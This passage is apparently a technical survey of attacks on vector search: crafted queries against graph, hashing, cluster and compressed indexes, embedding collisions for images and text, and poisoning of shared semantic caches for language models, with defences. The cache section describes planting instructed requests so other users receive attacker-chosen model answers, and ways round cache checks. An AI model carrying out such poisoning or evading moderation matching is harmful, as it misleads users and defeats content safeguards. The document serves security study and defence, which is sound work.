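They applied it to seven datasets, including word vectors, newspaper articles and images, with up to 5 million vectors each. They measured a query's difficulty by the share of the collection that an index had to compare with it to reach a recall of 0.95, which at k = 10 means finding all ten neighbours. On HNSW and IVF, low-contrast queries generally took more comparisons than high-contrast ones, and the method could produce harder queries than those supplied with the datasets. Among other exceptions, IVF on astronomical data took about the same effort at every contrast target. Adding random noise to stored vectors, a common way to make test queries, gave queries no harder than the supplied ones. On a 48-core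 machine, generating one hard query over 5 million vectors took 11 to 19 seconds.

An operator sets ef_search, the length of the candidate list, once for all queries, so a query that needs a longer list will miss some of its nearest neighbours. To that extent, Ceccarello and colleagues' method finds crafted queries that cause index errors on real data. But they tuned the index separately for each query and measured the search effort each one needed, so they do not show what an index with fixed settings would have returned.

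Low-contrast queries are limited as an attack on the graph because exact search would also return barely related items. At a contrast of 1.05, the tenth-nearest vector is 95% as far from the query as the average one, so the failure is mostly an embedding error. To evade a search, an attacker needs a query with a close match that the graph misses. The method also requires the distance from the query to every stored vector, and so a copy of the collection. It produces a vector, so someone typing into a search box would still have to find words that the model turns into that vector.

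These obstacles matter less for a tester, because the tester has the vectors. Among queries made this way, the ones to look at are those for which exact search still finds a related item.

### Text queries over images

Queries can differ from the stored data even when nobody has crafted them to. For example, when a user searches a collection of images with text, one model embeds the text and another embeds the images. Training pulls matching pairs together, but text and image vectors still occupy somewhat different regions. Researchers call such queries out-of-distribution.

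*Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Hua, Mo et al., 2025) reports that accuracy dropped sharply for certain queries on Alibaba's shopping platform. The paper divides the search into a walk from the entry point to the vicinity of the query and a search within that vicinity. On four datasets with text queries over images or video, HNSW with a list of 100 completed the walk for most queries, meaning that it found at least one of the 100 true neighbours, but it then often found only some of the rest.

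This happens because the index links stored vectors to other stored vectors near them. A query that lies among the data has neighbours that are also neighbours of one another, so reaching one leads to the others. Ceccarello and colleagues plotted the neighbourhoods of four queries over word vectors. The easy queries showed this pattern, while the neighbours of the hard ones were closer to their own neighbours than to the query. *RoarGraph* (2024) likewise attributes the poor results of HNSW and NSG on text-to-image search to widely scattered true neighbours. The index it proposes uses past queries to decide which images to link, and reached a recall@100 of 0.99 on two collections where no other graph index in the comparison could practically do so.

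Hua and colleagues repair an existing graph while it is in use. They look for past queries whose neighbours are hard to reach from one another, and add links between those neighbours. At 99% recall, their index answered out-of-distribution queries up to 6.88 times as fast as HNSW. The repairs have to continue because queries change over time. On a shopping platform, about 10% of queries from a newer period lay far from those from an older one. This method also makes the query log an input to the index, so it makes sense to leave out queries from accounts that look automated or hostile.

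An attacker needs no special skill to exploit this weakness, because typing an unusual description into an image search may be enough to make it miss some of the right results. The search usually reaches the right area, so the results that replace the missing ones tend to come from that area.

### Vectors that no query can reach

In the failures described so far, a different query or a longer list would have found the missing item. But no query can find a stored vector that has no incoming links, unless that vector is the entry point.

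Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, traced how vectors can become unreachable in the widely used hnswlib code. The index only marks a deleted item, and later reuses its place for a new one. It then recomputes the links of the deleted item's neighbours, which can remove the last link to another vector. In their example, the only link to a vector v comes from d, so v becomes unreachable when the index replaces d.

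Xiao and colleagues deleted a random 5% of an image dataset and reinserted the same vectors, then repeated this about 3,000 times, which is equivalent to replacing the whole collection about 150 times. By then 3% to 4% of the vectors were unreachable, even with a higher ef_search, and recall had fallen by about 3%. They propose a changed update procedure that leaves fewer vectors unreachable, and a small second index that holds the unreachable ones and is searched alongside the main index for every query.

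Targeted deletion could be quicker. A marketplace seller who owned item d could hide a competitor's item v by withdrawing d. To do this deliberately, the seller would have to know that v depends on d, and the search interface does not show the graph's links. The seller could instead repeatedly withdraw and relist many items around the competitor's, but nobody seems to have measured how often that would work.

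To find unreachable vectors, Xiao and colleagues ask the index for as many results as it holds and treat any vector not returned as unreachable. An operator can also search for each stored vector using itself as the query. This needs no exact search for comparison, since the right answer is the vector itself or an identical copy. It also catches vectors that have links but are hard to find. It would probably miss Indyk and Xu's trap, because a search for the stored vector a goes straight to P′ and finds a.

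Damaging the links directly is far more destructive. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced 80% of the neighbours in a graph of text passages with the most distant passages. HNSW's recall of relevant passages in its top 1,000 fell from 0.742 to 0.137. Random replacements did almost as much damage as distant ones. In a run with ef_search at 16, random replacements cut recall from 0.303 to 0.062, and distant ones cut it to 0.048. A search that started from passages sharing words with the query, instead of from a fixed entry point, lost much less recall, falling from 0.857 to 0.779. Rewriting the links requires access to the index itself, so these results show how much recall depends on protecting the index file.

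Insertion order also affects the graph, because the index chooses each new vector's neighbours from those already there. DiskANN's usual build goes through the collection twice in random order, so whoever supplied the data cannot control the order. An index that inserts items as they arrive lacks this protection. There is little evidence on whether an attacker could exploit this. Indyk and Xu changed the order of the points when they tested NSW, a forerunner of HNSW, but they do not compare one order with another.

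### Can the attacker choose what comes back?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns misses. A graph search ranks the vectors it finds by their distance from the query, so an index error can raise an unwanted item's rank only if the search misses vectors closer to the query. If k is 10 and the item is the 60th-nearest to the query, the search has to miss at least 50 of the 59 closer vectors to return it.

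Wang and colleagues found misses on that scale in DiskANN even for ordinary questions. But to retrieve one particular item, an attacker has to find a query that is already fairly near the item and also near a gap in the graph that hides almost all the items closer to the query. No published attack on a real graph index does this with the query alone. Moving the query closer to the item until exact search also returns it would be simpler, but that exploits the embedding model rather than the index.

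Someone who built a collection like Indyk and Xu's could, in a sense, steer the search, because they would decide where block P goes and could attach any text to its points. But this would take 100,000 points in a collection of a million to mislead one query, when a single point planted next to the query would be enough. Attackers who want to choose the result therefore plant items, and on a graph index they also have to make sure that the search reaches them. Chen and colleagues do this by planting documents that link to one another in HNSW.

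If the attacker only wants the search to miss a match, the index error is enough. Suppose a moderation system blocks an upload when the nearest stored violation is within a distance of 5,000. With the distances from the plane example, exact search finds point a at 4,123 and the system blocks the upload, but graph search finds only the corner of P at 6,000 and the system lets the upload through. The uploader learns the outcome at once and, if blocked, can try another edit of the same image.

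A tester can measure this exposure by querying the index with many edited copies of known violations. An exact search over the violations alone would catch the copies that only the index misses. A longer candidate list would also catch them, unless the missing vector has become unreachable in the graph, in which case the graph would have to be rebuilt for the index to find it.

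## Crafted queries against hashing, cluster and compressed indexes

A search over hash tables or clusters misses an item when it never opens a list that holds the item. This is simpler than the way a graph search misses items, and it makes the misses easier to find from the search results alone, because the results of each query show whether the search opened one of those lists.

### Walking away from an isolated point

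Kapralov and colleagues used those answers to attack LSH for bit strings. For a radius r and a factor c, if some stored string differs from the query in at most r bits, the index should return one that differs in at most cr bits. If it returns nothing instead, it fails.

The default test has 1,000 strings of 300 bits, with r = 30 and c = 2. A stored string 60 bits from the query agrees with it at a random position with probability 0.8, so each hash function reads 31 positions to lower the chance of a match to 0.8³¹, or about 1 in 1,000. A string 30 bits away matches with probability 0.9³¹, or 0.038, which is about once in 26.2 tables. Multiplying that number by a setting λ, here 4, and rounding up gives 105 tables. A string 30 bits away then shares a bucket with the query in four tables on average, and the chance that it never shares one is (1 − 0.038)¹⁰⁵, or 1.7%.

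The attack looks for one of these missed queries:

1. Choose a stored string z that differs from every other stored string in at least 2cr bits (here 120), and start with a query equal to z.
2. Copy the query and flip random bits of the copy, choosing only bits that still agree with z, until it differs from z in 60 bits. The index usually returns nothing for the copy.
3. Line up the strings between the query and the copy, each one flip from the next. Halve this line repeatedly, asking the index each time, to find the flip at which z disappears.
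4. Make only that flip in the query, discard the others, and return to step 2. Stop when the index returns nothing for the query itself.

Every table that still matched just before the flip in step 3 must read the flipped bit, because otherwise the index would still have found z. Flipping that bit therefore removes at least one matching table. Early in the walk, a random flip works just as well, because a single bit affects about ten of the 105 tables. When only four matching tables remain, a random flip removes at least one of them about 37% of the time, while the walk always does. The attack succeeds if 30 or fewer flips leave no matching table.

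Step 3 takes up to six queries per flip and the other checks take two, so a full walk of 30 flips takes about 240 queries. Trying random strings 30 bits from z takes more queries as λ grows.

| λ | Tables | Random queries missed | Random queries needed on average | Most queries in one walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 105 | 1.7% | 59 | 240 |
| 8 | 209 | 0.03% | 3,400 | 240 |
| 12 | 314 | 0.0005% | 200,000 | 240 |

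At the default setting, random search is therefore more efficient. Kapralov and colleagues also found this at very small λ, but at modest values the walk had an exponential advantage. The walk fails more often as λ rises, however. In their tests on random data, fairly modest values of λ were enough to stop it from succeeding within the radius r, and they suggest that raising λ may be a sufficient defence against this attack.

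By their theorem, the number of queries grows with log(1/δ) rather than 1/δ, where δ is the index's failure probability. With λ = 4, the theorem requires about 6 × 10¹⁹ stored strings, far more than in practice, so the evidence for ordinary collections comes from the experiments.

### What happened on real data

The walk relies on z being isolated. When the query is within 60 bits of an isolated z, the index can return only z or nothing, so each answer shows whether any table still matches. If other items lie nearby, the index may return one of them, and the answer no longer shows whether a table matches z. Two random 300-bit strings differ in about 150 bits, so many points in random data are isolated, but real data are more crowded.

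Kapralov and colleagues tried the walk on handwritten digits, records of visits to Microsoft's website and descriptions of mushrooms, all converted to bit strings. They used up to 10,000 items from each collection and set r to 15% of the string length. On most datasets, the walk found missed queries reliably only at distances well beyond r, where the index isn't guaranteed to return anything. The most isolated real points had neighbours closer than 2cr.

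A miss beyond r still counts as an index error in a test against exact search, which would return z. The miss matters if the application needs matches at that distance, so the operator of a moderation system should set r to the largest change an uploader might make while keeping the copy recognisable.

The attacker also has to control individual bits. An interface that accepts raw vectors or bit strings allows this, but a text search box does not.

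### Making unrelated items share a bucket

An attacker may instead want two different inputs to land in the same bucket. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* (2023) shows how to do this for SimHash, which records which side of each of several random planes a vector lies on. The target was FLoC, Google's trial of grouping browsers by browsing history. The attack starts with a list of 32 websites and uses an optimisation program to choose a subset with a given hash. It was efficient for the hash lengths tested, 5 to 25 bits, which include the 13 to 20 bits used in the FLoC trials.

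Such a collision achieves little in an ordinary LSH index, which compares the query with everything in the bucket and drops the unrelated item because it is far away. It is dangerous in systems that treat a shared bucket as a match. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) examines caches that reuse a language model's earlier work when a new prompt resembles an old one, some of which use LSH to decide what counts as similar. Broader buckets let the cache reuse work more often, but they also make it easier to craft a prompt that matches someone else's unrelated one. Checking the distance between the full vectors before reusing an entry would catch collisions that come only from the hash, but not prompts that the embedding model itself places close together.

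### A neighbour across the cluster border

IVF can fail badly even with only two clusters. Suppose their centres are (0, 0) and (10, 0) and the search opens one cluster. A query at (4.9, 0) is 4.9 from the left centre and 5.1 from the right one, so the search opens the left cluster. The nearest stored vector, at (5.1, 0), is only 0.2 away but lies just across the border in the right cluster. If the best item in the left cluster is at (2, 0), the search returns that item, which is 2.9 away, or 14.5 times as far.

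The ratio grows without limit as the query and its neighbour move closer to the border. With the two points at (4.99, 0) and (5.01, 0), it is about 150. Searching both clusters removes the error.

*AttentionIndex* (2026) notes that cluster means suit inner-product search because the query's score against the mean equals the average score of the cluster's members. However, a low average can hide one excellent match. If one item scores 0.95 and 99 others score 0.10, the mean scores about 0.11, so the cluster ranks below one whose items all score 0.30.

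Ordinary image edits can cause border misses. Fernandez, Douze and colleagues (2022), in *Active Image Indexing*, indexed a million images and searched for 10,000 of them after edits such as changes to brightness and contrast. They measured how often the original was the top result, averaged over the unedited images and 13 kinds of edit.

| Index | Time per query | Original returned first |
|---|---|---|
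| Exact search | 252 ms | 0.99 |
| IVF-PQ, 1 of 4,096 clusters opened | 0.38 ms | 0.45 |
| IVF-PQ, 16 of 4,096 clusters opened | 0.42 ms | 0.79 |
| IVF-PQ, 32 of 512 clusters opened, longer codes | 1.9 ms | 0.92 |
| IVF alone, 1,024 clusters | 0.32 ms | 0.47 |
| Product quantization alone | 5.71 ms | 0.92 |

They chose the one-cluster setting to make the problem visible. Most of the loss comes from the clusters, judging by a comparison of IVF alone with product quantization alone, which reads every code. When only one cluster is searched, recall cannot exceed the probability that an edited image stays in its original cluster, however loose the distance threshold. Searching 16 clusters instead of one raised the result from 0.45 to 0.79 and added only 0.04 milliseconds.

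The number of clusters a search needs to scan depends on the data. *SieveIVF* (2026) measured this on four workloads for removing duplicates from training data. In three of them, the eight clusters nearest the query held at least 99.77% of the true close neighbours. In the fourth, the nearest eight held 93.76% and the nearest 16 held 98.31%. An operator who copies a setting from another collection may therefore miss many more close neighbours than expected.

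### Measuring how close an item is to the border

For an index that uses Euclidean distance, an operator can calculate how far a query must be from a stored item before the search can miss its cluster. Let x be the item, a its own cluster centre and b another centre. The distance from x to the border between them is

(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖).

In the two-cluster example, this gives (26.01 − 24.01)/20 = 0.1. With more clusters, the calculation must be repeated for every other centre. If the search opens P clusters, the P-th smallest result is a safe distance for x, meaning any query closer to x than this opens x's cluster. A query that misses this cluster must be nearer to P other centres than to a, so it must be across at least P borders from x.

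Computing an item's safe distance needs no test queries, and the result holds for crafted queries as well as random ones. In a moderation system, the operator can compare this distance with how far typical edits move the item's embedding. If the distance is too small, the operator can add the item to a short list that the system always searches exactly.

No published attack seems to push a query across an IVF border on purpose, but a similar method exists as a defence. Fernandez and colleagues imperceptibly changed an image's pixels before publication to move its vector closer to its stored code and cluster centre, so that edited copies would stay in the same cluster. This raised the one-cluster result from 0.45 to 0.75 and took about 40 milliseconds per image. An uploader who had the embedding model and the cluster centres could use the same kind of optimisation to push a copy out of the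 original's cluster. The defence works only for images that the operator can change before copies circulate, which rules out most material that a moderator wants to block.

An attacker who doesn't know the cluster centres could start from a known item and move the query away until the item disappeared from the results. The halving search from the LSH attack would find that point quickly. The index would still return the closest item in the clusters it searched, so the attacker would have some control over which clusters those were but could not freely choose the result.

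### Different items with the same code

Product quantization can rank an unrelated item above a close one because it compares the query with rounded vectors. In a two-dimensional example, the codebook for each coordinate contains only 0 and 10, and the query is (4.8, 4.8).

| Stored item | Code stands for | True distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (4.9, 4.9) | (0, 0) | 0.14 | 6.79 |
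| B = (0.1, 0.2) | (0, 0) | 6.58 | 6.79 |
| C = (4.9, 5.1) | (0, 10) | 0.32 | 7.08 |

A and B have the same code, so the search gives them the same score. B also ranks above C, although B is about 20 times as far from the query as C is. Rescoring all three with their full vectors restores the right order, but if the shortlist has only two places, A and B fill them and C is left out.

A bound on the rounding error shows how long the shortlist must be. Suppose every stored vector lies within distance e of its rounded version, and the nearest neighbour is at distance D from the query. The neighbour's estimated distance is then at most D + e. Any item ranked ahead of it also has an estimated distance of at most D + e, so its true distance is at most D + 2e. A shortlist of R items can therefore lose the neighbour only if at least R other items lie within D + 2e of the query. With D = 1 and e =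 0.2, those items lie within 1.4.

Rescoring thus repairs collisions when few items lie in that range, but many collections are denser. In one image collection, Loh and Lee found the 100 nearest items within 1.1 times the distance of the nearest, so a shortlist of 100 could fill up with near ties. The bound also covers only items whose codes the search reads, which in an IVF-PQ index excludes items in clusters the search skips.

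Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Deep Product Quantization Network for Image Retrieval*, attacked the codes directly. They changed each pixel of a query image by at most 8 on a scale of 255, so that the parts of its embedding moved away from the codebook entries they had matched. They scored the results with mean average precision, which is higher when relevant images rank nearer the top and has a maximum of 100.

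On 9,000 small images from ten classes, an attack aimed at the codebook cut the score from between 81 and 87 to between 7 and 17. A basic attack that ignored the codebook and only pushed the embedding away from its original position cut it to between 12 and 28, so aiming at the codebook took off another 5 to 15 points. The paper did not report exact search on the uncompressed vectors, so even this extra damage may be partly an embedding error.

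Queries crafted against 16-bit codes worked about as well against 24-bit and 36-bit codes from the same model, so changing the code length gave almost no protection. Switching to a model from a different family helped much more. The attack then lowered the score by 24.9 points on average, compared with 68.5 and 51.6 points within the two families. The weakness therefore lay mostly in the embedding model, and rescoring with full vectors would still compare the same displaced query with the same stored images.

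Nor does rescoring help against planted vectors, to which IVF and IVF-PQ remain exposed at practical settings, as Li and colleagues found.

### Indexes that never miss

The LSH guarantee fails because the attacker's queries come to depend on the index's random choices. An index without random choices avoids this problem, but Woodruff and Zhou (2026) note in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* that such an index's building time and memory grow exponentially with the number of dimensions unless the data meet strong conditions. Most proposals keep the randomness and limit what an attacker can do with it.

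One approach is to choose the hash functions so that a near string always shares a bucket with the query. A basic version for 300-bit strings and r = 30 cuts every string into 31 blocks and builds a table for each block. Two strings that differ in at most 30 bits cannot differ in all 31 blocks, so they share at least one bucket. But the blocks are only nine or ten bits long, so a query over a million random strings would share a bucket with about 40,000 of them by chance.

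More elaborate constructions avoid most of that overhead. Kapralov and colleagues cite one by Thomas Ahle from 2017 whose time and memory grow with the collection at about the same rate as those of ordinary LSH. They recommend indexes without misses for sensitive uses. *Adversarially Robust Approximate Furthest Neighbor* (2026) points out that the speed guarantee still assumes queries do not depend on earlier answers. An attacker might therefore find queries that hit very full buckets and take a long time. If the service cuts off slow searches, these queries produce misses again.

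### Many copies of the index

Searching several independent copies of an index can make it unlikely that any query exists that all of them miss. In the default test of Kapralov and colleagues, about 2 × 10⁴⁴ strings lie within 30 bits of a stored string, and one index misses each of them with a probability of at most 1.7%. With 27 copies, the chance that any of these strings is missed by every copy is below 0.1%. That takes 2,835 tables for 1,000 stored strings, so exact search, with 1,000 comparisons, would be simpler.

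For larger collections, the number of copies has to grow roughly with the number of dimensions d. The index can hold enough copies that most of them answer any given query correctly, and keep the search fast by using only a few, chosen at random for each query. Learning the hash functions doesn't help an attacker, because no query makes most of the copies fail. The index needs about d times the memory, or 768 times for a typical text embedding.

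*On Differential Privacy for Adaptively Solving Search Problems via Sketching* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of copies by hiding the random choices behind each one. Differential privacy adds noise to a published result so that it reveals almost nothing about any single record. Here the records are those random choices. Each copy the search consults returns all the near items it found. The index counts how many copies returned each item, adds noise to the counts, and returns the item with the highest noisy count.

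The leaks from successive answers add up slowly, so for Q queries the method needs about √Q × s copies, where s is the largest number of stored items within cr of any query. It uses less memory than d copies only if √Q × s is less than d, so with d = 768 and s = 1 the saving ends after about 590,000 queries. A service with 100,000 queries a day would reach that limit in six days and then need a fresh set of copies. According to *Adversarially Robust Approximate Furthest Neighbor*, defences of this kind also fail if the random choices leak.

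### Answers that reveal nothing about the tables

Andoni, Haris, Kelman and Onak, in *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, use fairness to get the same protection. A fair index returns an item chosen uniformly at random from all those within r of the query, or nothing if there are none, and it uses new random numbers for each query. Its answers then depend on the data and the query but not on the hash functions.

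This removes the signal that the LSH walk relies on. In the ordinary index, a query between 30 and 60 bits from z only sometimes returns z, and the difference reveals which bits the tables read. A fair index always returns nothing at those distances. Within 30 bits it always returns z, apart from rare errors.

A fair index must find every item within r, so it needs more tables. With the default settings and a million queries, the proof's condition requires 711 tables instead of 105. Memory does not otherwise grow with the number of queries. An attacker can slow the search, because it has to sort through items between r and cr. The extra work grows with D, the number of items within cr divided by one more than the number within r. Planting 100,000 items just outside r, around a query with one true match, makes D about 50,000.

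Andoni and colleagues give two designs whose speed does not depend on the data. The first divides the collection into groups and gives each group about √Q copies of an index that only detects whether the group contains a near item. The search takes a noisy vote among a few copies, then compares the query with every item in a group where the result is yes. The second divides the space between r and cr into rings. The number of items must have a limited increase in at least one ring, so the index privately picks such a ring and runs the fair search there.

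The table estimates the costs for a million 768-bit strings, a million queries and c = 2, using the exponents in their theorems. The estimates leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| Design | Items examined per query | Table entries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSH | 100 | 10⁸ |
| One copy per dimension | 100 | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Private choice among copies | 100 × s | 10¹¹ × s |
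| Fair choice | 100 + D | 10⁸ |
| Groups with a noisy vote | 4,000 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Rings | 1,900 | 2 × 10¹² |
| Exact search | 1,000,000 | none |

At four bytes an entry, the ring design would need about 8 TB of tables for strings that occupy 96 MB. On these figures, only the fair index looks practical at this size, and only where outsiders cannot fill a query's neighbourhood.

All these guarantees concern the radius r and the factor c. With c = 2, an index can meet the guarantee by returning an item almost 2r away, even when another item is nearly identical to the query. An operator who needs the closest item has to choose a small r or compare the candidates by exact distance.

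Kapralov and colleagues tested two defences with limited memory on random data. The first kept several copies of the index and consulted a few at random for each query. It resisted the walk better than an ordinary index with at least as many hash functions, and few of the queries that the attack found failed in at least half of 100 repeats. The second added noise to a vote among the copies. The attack found more misses against this defence, because the noise sometimes made the index return nothing even when every copy had found an item. But fewer than half of those queries failed again in at least 10 of 100 repeats. The noisy vote revealed less about the tables but caused more failed searches for ordinary users.

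## Crafted queries against the embedding model

Every index, including exact search, takes the query's vector as given. If an attacker can make the embedding model map a picture of a flower to the vector of a picture of a tower, even exact search will return towers. The error is in the embedding, so no index setting can fix it.

### Images

Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, begin with two pictures: a carrier, which a person will see, and a target, whose search results they want. They look for an image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

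(1 − cosine similarity between x and the target) + λ × (average squared pixel difference between x and the carrier)

The first term shrinks as the two vectors get closer. The second keeps the picture looking like the carrier, and λ sets how much that matters. Starting from the carrier, the method calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would alter the sum, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The simplest version took about two seconds per image. Many different pixel changes can bring the vectors closer, because a large photo has millions of pixel values and its embedding has only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers.

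One variant, run with four settings of λ, matches statistics of the network's internal activations on photos of Paris landmarks. The last column gives the reported distortion figures converted to the usual pixel scale.

| λ | Similarity to the target | Typical change to a pixel value, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.767 | 7 |

Even with no penalty, the search settled on an image much closer to the carrier than to the target. Other work replaces the penalty with a hard cap. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024), for example, limits the change in each pixel value of a planted image to 16 out of 255.

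When Tolias and colleagues knew every detail of the retrieval system, the disguised queries scored the same as the originals on the Paris photos, with a mean average precision of 41.3 out of 100. On a system that shrank images to 512 pixels, the score fell from 49.7 to 29.0, but it fell only to 37.8 when the image was blurred during optimisation. The disguised queries did much worse on an unknown network. Those optimised against both AlexNet and ResNet18 scored 6.6 on VGG16, where the originals scored 54.0.

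### Text

Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker cannot change a query by arbitrarily small amounts. Swapping one token for another moves the embedding in a discrete jump. Trying every combination is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10⁸⁹ texts of 20 tokens.

*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) lets each position in the text hold a weighted blend of all the tokens. These blends change smoothly, so the method can adjust them as it would adjust pixels. It then turns them into real tokens from left to right, keeping the few best partial texts at each step, and starts again from the result if the similarity can still rise. To stop the search from copying its target, the paper removes the target's words and the 500 to 2,000 most similar ones from the vocabulary.

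The first version of the attack produces nonsense text. In the second, a language model proposes each next word, and the attack picks among the proposals by a weighted sum of similarity and fluency. One of the attacked systems suggests chat replies. Like most vector search, it embeds the conversation and each candidate reply separately. Nonsense collisions ranked first among the candidate replies 99.8% of the time, and fluent ones 86.0%.

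Fluency makes collisions harder to filter. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. A perplexity threshold that removed 90% of the nonsense collisions would have removed 5.2% of genuine chat text, while one that removed 90% of the fluent collisions would have removed 93.8%.

Song and colleagues assumed full access to the model. In a separate test on models that detect paraphrases, 64.5% of the nonsense collisions built for one BERT model also fooled a second that differed only in its random seed. None fooled RoBERTa, a model with different pretraining.

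### Nonsense strings and current models

Newer embedding models remain vulnerable to crafted queries. In *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026) replaced real queries with strings of 64 short letter and number groups. Their search changes one group at a time and keeps the change only if it moves the string's vector closer to the real query's vector. The search needs a copy of the embedding model but does not use stored documents, rankings or the model's gradients. With 50,000 attempts per query, it took an average of 5 to 15 seconds per query on a data-centre processor.

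They then counted how often the real query's top result also ranked first for the string, or at least in its top five. The text rows give the range over three open models (BGE-base, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and Jina v5 Nano).

| Task | Same top result | Among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a request to an intent | 83–90% | 99% |
| Choosing a software tool (API-Bank) | 69–91% | 97–100% |
| Finding a past chat message (LongMemEval) | 38–63% | 65–91% |
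| Finding a scientific abstract | 53–64% | 80–89% |
| Finding a medical document | 30–44% | 56–77% |
| Finding a photo from a caption (two models) | 15–27% | 40–53% |
| Finding a photo from a photo (one model) | 37% | 65% |

Random strings almost never had this effect, and shuffling the groups of an optimised string sharply reduced it.

Part of the result follows from geometry. Suppose every vector has length 1, and the crafted string's vector has cosine similarity c with the real query's. The two vectors are then √(2 − 2c) apart, and the score of any stored item can change by no more than that distance. At c = 0.99 the limit is 0.141. If two items scored 0.90 and 0.50 for the real query, the first scores at least 0.759 for the crafted string and the second at most 0.641, so their order cannot change. This limit applies even to collections the attacker has never seen.

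The strings did not get that close, however. With BGE-base on the scientific abstracts, the average similarity was 0.826, which allows each score to move by up to 0.59. The top result is then certain to stay first only if it led the runner-up by at least 1.18, and hardly any search has a gap that large. The high survival rates are therefore an empirical finding that the similarity alone does not guarantee. The remaining difference between the two vectors probably affects the leading candidates' scores in much the same way. In the intent test with BGE-base, the original top item's score fell for 79.7% of the strings, but the item stayed first in 89.0% of those cases.

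The strings transferred poorly to independently trained models. They also lost much of their effect when a second model re-ranked the results by reading query and document together, and when the search used ColBERTv2, which compares texts token by token. A ready-made gibberish detector rejected every string, along with 1.0% to 4.4% of genuine queries. This is an easy defence to add to text search, but image search has no equivalent. The detector may not stop attackers who also optimise their strings for fluency. Gupta and colleagues did not try this, but Song and colleagues did on older models.

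### When someone else pays

In these experiments, the person who sends the disguised query also receives the results. If they could have sent the real query, the disguise gives them only secrecy. Tolias and colleagues propose the method for that purpose, so that someone could check whether a private photo is in an index without uploading it.

A crafted query can harm people other than its author only if the system around the search has a further fault. The system may return one user's results to another, use a stranger's text as the query, act on someone's content because it matched, or rely on the search itself to keep documents hidden.

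### Shared answer caches

A semantic cache stores each question's vector with the language model's answer. When a new question's cosine similarity to a stored one passes a threshold, the cache returns the stored answer without running the language model.

If many users share the cache, an attacker can add entries to it by asking questions. The attacker's request contains an instruction that makes the model produce a chosen answer, and wording that puts the request's vector close to the vector of a question other people will ask. The next person to ask that question gets the attacker's answer. The cache returns this answer directly, whereas a RAG system passes retrieved text through a model, which may ignore it.

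*From Similarity to Vulnerability* measured this with 50 benign questions, on caches whose embedding model and threshold the attacker could not see. The attacker optimised each request on a public model and used response times to tell whether the cache had answered. In GPTCache, an open-source cache, 86.9% of the questions hit the planted entry, and 81.1% of the answers carried out the planted instruction. The hit rate was 80.6% on Amazon Bedrock and 88.3% on Microsoft's Azure API Management. A quieter version of the attack, which ran nearly all its trials on the attacker's own model, had hit rates of 83.1%, 78.2% and 86.7% on the same three systems, in that order.

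The paper also tested attacks optimised against one small public embedding model when the cache uses another. With the same model on both sides, 92% to 94% of the requests hit. Between MiniLM and GTE the rate was 79% to 80%, and between E5 and BGE it was 82% to 87%. When the attacker's model came from one of these pairs and the cache's model from the other, 50% to 60% of the requests hit.

These rates are far higher than those for disguised search queries. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found lower but still substantial rates, with requests optimised for a BGE model colliding in other model families 23% to 65% of the time. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that planted text also transfers to other embedding models, though more weakly. Cache attacks probably transfer better than disguised search queries because a cache hit only requires the similarity to pass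 a threshold, whereas a disguised query has to preserve a ranking among close competitors. Keeping the embedding model secret therefore protects a cache less than it protects a document search.

Caches also return wrong answers without an attacker. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) replayed 63,796 real chatbot prompts through a cache with a threshold of 0.90. In 84.2% of the hits, the stored prompt was not equivalent to the new one, so the stored answer did not fit.

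### Checking a cached answer before serving it

In Liang and colleagues' defence, when a question matches a stored one, a small model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and the cache serves the stored answer only if the two openings have similar embeddings. For three of the four kinds of attack they tested, this cut the hit rate of successfully planted entries from between 79% and 95% to at most 4%. For the fourth, which adds false background text to the question, the hit rate fell from 97% to 14%. Hits on genuine paraphrases also fell, from between 95% and 100% to between 85% and 93%. The check took 68.6 milliseconds per query. An attacker can get past it by having the model give the correct answer first and the harmful part afterwards, which worked in 17.0% of attempts. In most of those cases, the victim would have read the right answer before the wrong one.

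Zhang and colleagues compared several defences, setting each to reject about 5% of valid hits. They used three kinds of planted request: a question with a machine-optimised suffix, a question with an appended instruction or false answer, and a fluent rewrite that leads the model to a wrong answer.

| Defence | Suffixes blocked | Appended text blocked | Fluent rewrites blocked | Added time per hit |
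|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity threshold | 95.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% | none |
| Perplexity filter | 42.5% | 2.4% | 4.6% | 79 ms |
| Start of a fresh answer | 100% | 36.8% | 39.3% | 109 ms |
| Language model as judge | 100% | 69.5% | 72.3% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion test | 98.2% | 95.6% | 82.0% | 0.02 ms |

The fresh-answer check did much worse in this comparison than in Liang and colleagues' own tests. The planted answers here were often factual errors, and a sentence naming the wrong mountain has nearly the same embedding as one naming the right mountain. Liang and colleagues mostly planted answers that clearly differed from the real one, such as advertisements and refusals.

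The deletion test is meant to catch planted requests, which combine a version of the victim's question with extra text that steers the answer. Removing the extra text brings a planted request closer to the victim's question, while removing part of an honest paraphrase usually takes it further away. The cache embeds shortened versions of each question when it stores the entry, so a lookup only has to compare vectors. The cache rejects a hit if a shortened version matches the new question better than the full version does and the removed text seems to have shaped the stored answer. An attacker who knew the victim's question and optimised directly against the test still succeeded 8.7% of the time, down from 58.7% with no defence.

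The surest fix is to give each user a separate cache. Planted entries then reach only the attacker, but the cache no longer saves work when different people ask the same thing.

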